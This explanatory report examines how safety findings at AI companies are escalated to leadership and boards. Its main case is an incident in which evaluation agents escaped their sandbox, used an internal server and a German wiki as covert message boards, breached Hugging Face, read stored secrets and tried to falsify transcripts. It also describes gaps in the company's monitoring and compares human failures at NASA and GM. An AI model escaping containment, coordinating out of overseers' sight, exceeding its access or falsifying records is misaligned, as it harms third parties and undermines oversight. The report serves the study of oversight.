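# How alarming findings inside AI companies reach, or fail to reach, leadership and boards

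## The steps from a finding to the board

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Their staff test these models for dangerous abilities and monitor them in use, and some of what they find is alarming. For example, a model may turn out to give real help with making a pathogen, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) may break out of the closed computer system in which engineers had confined it. Internal escalation is the process of bringing such evidence from staff or computer logs to people who can act on it, up to the chief executive and the board of directors. It matters because often only the chief executive and the board can stop the training of a model, hold back a product or decide to warn a government.

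### Who is involved

The researchers and engineers who train the models, or smaller teams responsible for safety and security, are usually the first to see evidence of danger. Evaluation teams test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Security teams guard the models against theft and keep them contained during tests. Monitoring staff review records of model behaviour that automatic filters have flagged.

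The company's safety framework largely determines what these teams look for. This published policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since used them as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI.

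OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from several departments, sits between the teams and the executives. For each release that falls under the framework, the panel reviews the test results and planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members to one-year terms and makes the final decision. The panel cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice, because leadership may decide without it. OpenAI published these rules in April 2025 and was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

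Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a stronger version of this role. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees resources for the safety framework and receives reports of violations. Few competitors describe anything similar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft, which mention a related role without describing it, scored 25% each.

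The board oversees the executives and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This legal form lets a board put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't ensure that the board hears about dangers. OpenAI's commercial arm answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee safety decisions. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised that this committee would be independent. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

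Companies in older industries often also have an internal audit team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. He draws on the Three Lines Model, a common scheme in which the people who provide a product manage its risks, specialist staff support and challenge them, and the auditors give the board a separate view of how well both are doing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit when Stelling and colleagues graded their frameworks, though a company may have auditors whom its framework does not mention.

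The teams themselves also change, and outsiders can find it hard to establish how. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. She worries that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. If she is right, the company could miss cases where two pieces of evidence look minor separately but serious together, though Jain's office could in principle connect them.

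### Findings, incidents and reports

A finding is evidence held inside a company that a model, safeguard or practice may cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has recognised it. For example, if a test log shows that a model can guide a beginner through making a known toxin, the company has a finding as soon as the log exists, even if nobody opens it.

An incident is an event that has already caused harm, involved unauthorised action or broken a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards when the models got round the controls isolating them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its short account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

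A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an engineer about to start a hacking test might notice that the test machine is connected to the internet and disconnect it.

A concern is looser than any of these. Someone holds or voices a worry, with or without evidence, such as a researcher's sense that the company is releasing models faster than the evaluation team can examine them. A noncompliance report is narrower, because in it an insider reports that the company is breaking its own safety framework. For example, Anthropic has committed to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks, such as sabotage by the model itself, well beyond those the company has already analysed in public. An employee who sees the company miss that deadline has grounds for a report.

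One event can fall under several of these headings, but a grave finding need not involve a breach of policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and its 2025 revision moved persuasion out of the document. A researcher who discovered that a model was unusually good at manipulating voters would therefore not necessarily have a violation of that framework to report. OpenAI does list harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, but it calls its approach there exploratory.

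### The six steps

Escalation means passing a finding upward to someone with more authority to act on it. Disclosure means telling anyone outside the company, whether a victim, a regulator, a government or the public. A finding that reaches the board passes through six steps.

1. Evidence exists. It may be a test result, a record of an agent's actions or a customer's complaint. Among the channels through which OpenAI expects to detect safety incidents are automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press.
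2. Someone recognises it. A person has to read the evidence and see that it is serious, which often takes judgement. Some of OpenAI's routine tests can help to rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it, so specialists have to weigh further evidence.
3. Someone reports it. The report may be a remark to a manager, a message to a safety team or a formal complaint. OpenAI lets any employee raise a suspected violation of its framework under a company-wide policy on raising concerns. Anthropic accepts named and anonymous reports and offers staff more than one recipient.
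4. Someone with authority receives it. Sending a report does not guarantee this. The message can wait in a queue, lose its detail in a summary, or stop with a group that can only advise.
5. Someone decides what to do. The options include stopping work, adding safeguards, and going ahead with the risk. An executive who understands the finding and changes nothing has also made a decision.
6. The company tells outsiders, or it does not. After an incident OpenAI examines whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is advisable. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions, and shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees.

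At Anthropic and OpenAI, directors ordinarily learn of a risk together with the decision executives have already made about it, and they depend on those executives for much of the account. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Trust. The order changes if Anthropic's case for proceeding rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, because the board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. At OpenAI, leadership decides, the board's safety committee can review the decision or demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

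How much goes to the committee, or even to the advisory group, is also partly discretionary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public use. The company adds that it "may" review its determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee, but that wording leaves open which ones it will review.

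Real cases do not always follow these steps in order. A company may first hear of a problem from a journalist, and an engineer who sees an agent attacking a stranger's server should cut the connection before reporting it. Not every finding should reach the board, because directors who received every flagged transcript would be no better informed than if they had received none. Someone has to sort the serious findings from the trivial ones, and the published policies are of limited help in doing this. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

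### Why the failures look alike from outside

Suppose that during a test an agent reaches the open internet and probes a hospital's server, without doing visible damage. The company may have kept no log of the agent's traffic, or kept one that nobody read. An engineer may have read the log and told no one, believing the security team already knew, or may have written to a manager who was about to change jobs and never passed the message on. The chief executive may have heard the full story and chosen to continue the test. Or the company may have stopped the test, fixed the fault and decided not to tell the hospital. In all six cases the hospital and the public hear nothing, just as if the agent had never reached the internet.

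Each failure calls for its own remedy. Better logging would help in the first version but not in the fifth. Protection for employees who speak up would not have helped where no employee had read the log, and a law requiring companies to report incidents can do little if the people responsible for reporting never learn of them. An outsider who hears nothing from the company cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

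In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations in a newly filed suit. OpenAI wrote the same month that it had strengthened its safeguards since July and now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses with tools. Even if the figure of 80 is right, it doesn't show who noticed each incident, whom they told, or what that person did.

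### Escalation and whistleblowing

An employee who escalates a finding reports it inside the company and leaves leadership to decide whether to tell outsiders. An employee who takes it to a regulator, legislator or journalist without the company's permission is whistleblowing. Many writers use "whistleblower" for both. When Schuett suggests that internal auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, he means a route that stays inside the company but bypasses executives to reach the board, which this report calls escalation.

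In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work with access to its internal systems as "embedded assessors". An employee who tells an assessor about a problem is speaking to an outsider, but one whom the company has invited in and whose access it controls. ITPro reports that OpenAI had promised "deep access", which could include discussions with the researchers responsible for the work. Critics found the terms much narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Under Apollo's published terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not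 approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

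## Evidence the company holds but nobody has read

Someone has to notice a finding before anyone can escalate it. When an AI agent works on a task, the computers running it usually save a transcript of its commands, the replies it received and its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself while working toward an answer. Network equipment and login systems also keep logs. AI companies therefore store far more evidence than their staff can read.

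Evidence can go through up to four stages. It is recorded when a computer saves it, flagged when a monitor (which may be a simple rule or another AI model) picks it out for attention, reviewed when a person looks at it, and understood when that person grasps what happened and how serious it is. An employee may review evidence without understanding it, for example by reading a transcript in which one AI agent leaves a note for another, taking it for a curiosity and closing the file. Escalation depends on understanding because employees pass on what they think they have seen.

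### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a software flaw and turn it into a working attack. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, they used that server to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

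In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents then began to use the server as a message board. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not name the team or anyone the team told.

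On June 27 a security tool flagged something in the research network that was scanning other machines for ways in. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but ExploitGym tests hacking ability, so the activity may have looked like a normal part of the test.

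The agents then put so much traffic through Artifactory that it failed late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that an intruder had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog, and hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The on-call responders had found the board eight days before the incident, and another team had seen it in use more than a month before.

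So people at OpenAI had looked at some of the most important evidence before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly on this point. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

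### How OpenAI learned of the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, the evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible had been in OpenAI's systems for several days.

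At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's login credentials. The alert concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own network, and nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

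On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. The exchange connected the two cases, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably involved. OpenAI told the public on July 21. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, drawing on a Reuters reconstruction, gives roughly the same dates and reports that employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19.

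OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to understand what its agents had done, and it needed the victim's help. It says its response teams then reported regularly to executive leadership. On July 21 it promised to take the completed review to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but its published accounts do not give the date when the chief executive or the directors first heard about the attack. Even after the company understood the attack, its information was incomplete. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

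### Why nobody read the transcripts sooner

OpenAI already had a system for reading transcripts. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (March 2026) reported that over five months an AI model had examined tens of millions of sessions in which agents wrote code for OpenAI's staff, and that about 1,000 alerts had needed human review. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, it examined sessions only after they had ended, and OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how much the system missed.

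The monitoring also covered many of the largest training runs, but OpenAI did not run it on the evaluations that led to the attack. Four people familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default, and that evaluations sometimes produced data faster than employees could follow. The sources are unnamed, but OpenAI has confirmed the lack of monitoring in this case.

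Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told IT Brew that the logs are "too much for any one human to handle" and suggested that language models read them continuously. His comments appear in *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", and estimated that it used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators already knew which week mattered and what had happened in it, information that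 isn't available to a monitor watching live activity.

The records may also be wrong. METR found that some agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR had not read OpenAI's report before publishing, so neither document makes clear whether METR and OpenAI are referring to the same copies of the records.

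METR's investigation cannot confirm which employees saw which warnings. It did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The dates when staff noticed things therefore come mainly from OpenAI.

### The cost of false alarms

Flagging evidence does not ensure that someone understands it in time. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 10 record real incidents. Its monitor catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, producing about 1,000 false alarms. One person reading 200 alerts a day would need five days to get through them. About one alert in a hundred is real, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 99 will expect the next to be harmless. If a million new transcripts arrive every day, the company needs five such reviewers to keep up.

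A five-day queue would have been too slow in July. The agents regained internet access on July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11.

The company could tune the monitor to flag only 0.01% of harmless transcripts, which would cut the false alarms to about 100, or half a day's reading. But a stricter monitor will usually miss more real incidents. If it misses two of the 10, the reviewers won't know, because they see only the flagged transcripts. Spot checks help little when incidents are so rare. Someone who reads 200 random unflagged transcripts has roughly a 0.04% chance of finding either of the missed incidents.

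### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of chains of thought in all training and evaluation runs where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. In June, on-call staff let a run continue after confirming that the agents were misusing Artifactory. Under the new rule, the same discovery should lead to a pause if the monitor or the staff rate it severe enough.

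On October 29 OpenAI published a fuller description of the system. According to *OpenAI*, an article on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, classifiers that need little compute first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, and an investigating agent can examine the whole history before the system alerts a person. OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers pass as harmless. In the invented example, rechecking 5% of the unflagged transcripts would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two missed incidents.

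OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and no independent check has been published. The replay is also an easy test if the company had already adjusted its monitors to that case. In August OpenAI said it had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor for its review of past transcripts better at catching the behaviour seen in the attack. It is unclear how much of that work went into the October system. An early alert would have stopped the attack only if someone had acted on it, which the staff on call in June did not do.

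A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. These figures also come from OpenAI, and one success does not show how often the monitors fail.

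OpenAI acknowledges that, because of false alarms, only alerts from its most advanced training runs can call someone out at any hour for now. Alerts from most other work wait for business hours, and the company has switched off these notifications for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

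METR and Redwood Research tried to defeat the monitoring as it stood on July 21, before the expansion. According to Diario TI's description of their October summary, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that kept working could put off review indefinitely. The testers called the exercise a pilot and did not assess later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. METR first reported that all of them were fixed, then corrected this on October 29.

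### Late discoveries at other companies

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported in August. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes Anthropic's breaches to a "miscommunication" that gave models internet access in three instances. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Some of the evidence may therefore have existed for about three months before the public heard of it, though the reports' dates don't show when Anthropic's staff first noticed it.

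Axios did not mention Google. A company missing from such a list may have had no incident, or it may not have searched its records. When an Australian parliamentary inquiry asked in October about unauthorised access to government systems, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). His answer is stronger evidence than a bare denial, but how much stronger depends on how many transcripts Anthropic searched and how well its method finds such cases.

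OpenAI's search of its own records shows how much evidence a company can hold without knowing it. By early October it was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) for past misbehaviour by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had told over 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, including the operator of an Australian Medicare portal.

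Sometimes an outsider sees the evidence first but cannot interpret it. In May, OpenAI agents discovered that they could write to DSEWiki, a German programming site, and turned it into another message board. They kept posting after the site's administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). In September, the press reported OpenAI's role.

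### Whether a company can conceal what it has not noticed

A company cannot conceal what it does not know, so OpenAI cannot have covered up the Hugging Face attack before July 19, when its staff began to trace the activity. The public evidence supports this. The people who contacted Hugging Face on July 17 would have had little reason to ask about OpenAI's own data if they had known the truth. Once OpenAI linked the two cases, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. This argument does not cover the events of May and June, because employees had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access by then. But failing to recognise how serious those events were, or to tell the right colleagues, is not concealment either.

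Leadership decides how much to monitor, and so decides which incidents the company can notice. OpenAI already had monitoring tools, and in August it calculated that their current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It chose not to run monitors on tests in which it had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. That monitoring would have required computing power, and OpenAI found the resources for it after the attack.

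The objection is right that executives who leave a dangerous activity unwatched must answer for what they then fail to learn. Whether they did anything worse depends on why they left it unwatched. OpenAI had expected its isolated test environment to stay isolated, and on that assumption it was reasonable, though mistaken, to monitor agents elsewhere first. It would be much more damaging if executives had heard that the evaluations were unmonitored and preferred not to know what was in the transcripts. Some employees say they warned about monitoring, but a warning alone does not show that executives preferred not to know.

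If outsiders blame a company only for incidents it knew about and kept quiet, it also has an incentive to monitor less. Regulators and the public can weaken this incentive by asking what share of its agents' activity a company monitors, how many alerts its staff read, and how many planted incidents its monitors catch. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October description gave no detection rates.

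## Why bad news is softened or withheld on the way up

An employee who recognises an alarming finding usually tells a manager rather than the chief executive. The manager decides whether to pass it on, and at every step someone can soften the message or drop it. The leaders who handled OpenAI's server failure in July 2026, for instance, did not know about the message board that another team had seen weeks earlier. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied how this happens in other organisations, and their explanations often apply at the same time.

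### Reluctance to carry bad news

People dislike giving bad news even when they are not to blame for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). A student took a telephone message telling another participant to call home at once about either good or bad news. Students generally passed on the request to call, but they were less likely to mention the kind of news when it was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages.

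Bond and Anderson, in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), asked people to tell someone their intelligence test result. People took longer to report a failure than a success, but only when the other person could see them. This suggests that messengers worry partly about how they look. If so, bad news should be easier to report in writing than face to face.

These experiments involved strangers and news about the recipient's own life. An engineer may be more reluctant to tell a manager that a model can help make a pathogen, because the manager may have built the model or promised a release date. But the engineer's job may include reporting such findings, which was not true of the students. The experiments show that the reluctance exists, but not how often it stops a serious warning at work.

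### Organisational silence

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence often begins with managers who fear criticism, or who believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. These managers make decisions among themselves and give staff few ways to comment. Employees compare experiences and conclude that raising problems is useless or dangerous, and new colleagues adopt this belief without testing it.

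Their article was theoretical and contained no new data. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin followed it in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. About 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, though some also feared punishment. The sample was small, and almost anyone who has worked for a few years could probably recall one such occasion, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often employees keep quiet about dangers.

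It is hard for executives to notice when staff withhold concerns, because an absence of complaints can mean either that the company is safe or that staff have given up complaining.

### Loss of information at each layer

Information is lost on the way up even when everyone is willing to pass it on. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used a model to explain why companies can't grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. In the model, each level of management carries out only a fraction of what the level above intended. The fractions multiply, so the losses grow with every added level. Losses compound in the same way when information travels up.

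Suppose an evaluation team knows ten important facts about a dangerous model, and its account passes through five people on the way to the chief executive. If each person passes on 80% of the important information they receive, the share remaining falls to 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. The chief executive hears about three of the ten facts, although nobody lied and each person did a fairly good job. If each person passed on 95%, about 77% would arrive.

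Real managers do not all lose the same share of information, and some add to it, for example by noticing that two teams have reported the same problem. The losses also follow a pattern. The independent board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, whose report NASA publishes, observed that information usually gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it rises. A summary's conclusion tends to survive while the assumptions and doubts behind it are lost. An executive may therefore read "no serious risk" and never learn that the engineers had little evidence for it.

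### Structural secrecy and normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket, called O-rings, failed. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the risk acceptable, though many people had concluded that they knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule.

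Diane Vaughan gave two connected explanations for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Structural secrecy means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from understanding what others know, even if nobody hides anything. A specialist sees one component, and a senior manager sees a short summary of hundreds. Normalisation of deviance means that people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

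The shuttle's design did not allow for gas to erode the O-rings, so the first erosion was a warning. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the seal could tolerate the damage, and approved the next flight. When worse erosion came, they compared it with erosion they had already accepted, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that they were right. The Columbia investigators found the same pattern with insulating foam. It broke off the fuel tank and damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and engineers came to see the damage as a repair cost.

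Vaughan's evidence is detailed, but it comes mainly from one agency and one disaster. Every organisation that runs complicated machines accepts small faults, and usually nothing happens. Someone who studies only disasters will find accepted faults behind them and may overestimate how dangerous it is to accept one. Her theory also describes gradual drift, so it does not fit the single decision by OpenAI staff to let the hacking test continue in June 2026.

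### What a direct line to the top changes

A direct line lets an employee take a finding to the chief executive, the directors or an officer who reports to them, without going through managers. Internal auditors, whom Schuett recommends for AI developers, are one example. In the illustrative company, a report that passes through one person instead of five would keep 80% of its content rather than 33%.

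But perhaps few employees would use such a line. If they sent one finding in ten directly and the other nine through the five managers, the average share arriving would rise only from 33% to 37%. A second route also protects a warning from a single manager who stops it. If 33% is instead the chance that a whole warning gets through the chain, two separate chains of five people would give it about a 55% chance of arriving by at least one, provided their failures are independent. They often aren't, because managers in both chains may share the belief that the problem is minor.

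A direct line to leadership can convey doubts that a summary would leave out, and it can bypass a manager who has reasons to keep quiet. It helps much less against normalisation, because an executive who already regards foam damage to the shuttle as routine may hear an engineer's warning in full and still dismiss it.

### The imagery requests before the loss of Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam hit its left wing. The next day, engineers reviewing launch film saw the strike, which was larger than any they had seen before. They couldn't see the damage, so they wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing in orbit.

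The investigators counted three requests. On January 17, Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film, asked a shuttle manager in person. On January 21, a contractor's manager phoned another shuttle manager. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. He did not go through the team running the mission, partly because the engineers were more comfortable with their own superiors. As a result, shuttle managers thought he was requesting something the engineers wanted but did not need.

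On January 22 one manager called the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the request stopped. Rocha's team heard that the answer was no and assumed that managers had considered its request, but the refusal was partly a response to the earlier one. A contractor's manager had said that only a "mandatory need" would justify the images. The engineers did not know what that meant, and they could hardly show that the damage was dangerous without the images.

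Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other members of his team said they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers.

On January 24 the team presented its analysis to engineers and managers. It had estimated the damage with a computer model, Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris in the model's test data. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the presentation, gave Ham's team a spoken summary without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit, but did not explain that the model was being used far outside its tested range. Nobody asked a technical question, and Ham concluded that the damage would only require repairs after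 landing. The official minutes left out the discussion.

A later exchange shows that engineers could correct managers. On January 26 Rocha wrote that Ham had been left with the false impression that the analysis was finished, and McCormack corrected this with her the next day. But by then the last part of the analysis had also found no danger to the flight. At NASA's Langley centre, another engineer simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results widely but shared the worst only with his managers and selected colleagues, which is consistent with the MUM effect.

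The engineers themselves formally concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight. Management received that conclusion accurately, but without the reasons to distrust it. Before the investigation's report was finished, its leader, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, Furniss reported on FlightGlobal. Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

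Shuttle managers said afterwards that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to raise it. The investigators replied that managers had at least as great a duty to make this possible, and had missed the engineers' concerns partly because they hadn't asked. Rocha had raised the matter, but only with his own superiors. A direct line would have helped him if he had thought it acceptable to use.

### The General Motors ignition switch

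In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling millions of small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. At a Senate hearing that July, a senator put the death toll at more than a dozen, and the count later rose. GM's directors hired former US attorney Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken about a decade. His team interviewed more than 230 people.

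GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall, and drivers complained about it. But the engineers classed the stalls as an annoyance, reasoning that a driver could still steer to the side of the road. Committees then debated whether a repair was worth its cost, which would hardly have mattered if they had recognised a safety defect, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) described one committee that included engineers from across the car's systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another. Yet the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the ignition switch could disable the airbags.

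In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so later investigators couldn't see why newer cars behaved differently in crashes. By 2007 GM knew that airbags were failing to open in some Cobalts, and people outside the company had connected this with the switch. According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), by 2011 GM staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and GM's outside lawyers had warned that the company might face punitive damages. The investigation was still unfinished in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and found the difference. GM took another ten months to order the recall.

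In his report on GM's faulty ignition switch, Valukas found that nobody had raised the problem with the highest levels of the company (GM Authority, 2014). He described employees who were reluctant to report problems upward or put safety concerns in writing. Witnesses told him of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. The failure seems to have come mostly from committees, each of which could treat the problem as somebody else's, rather than from a long chain of messengers.

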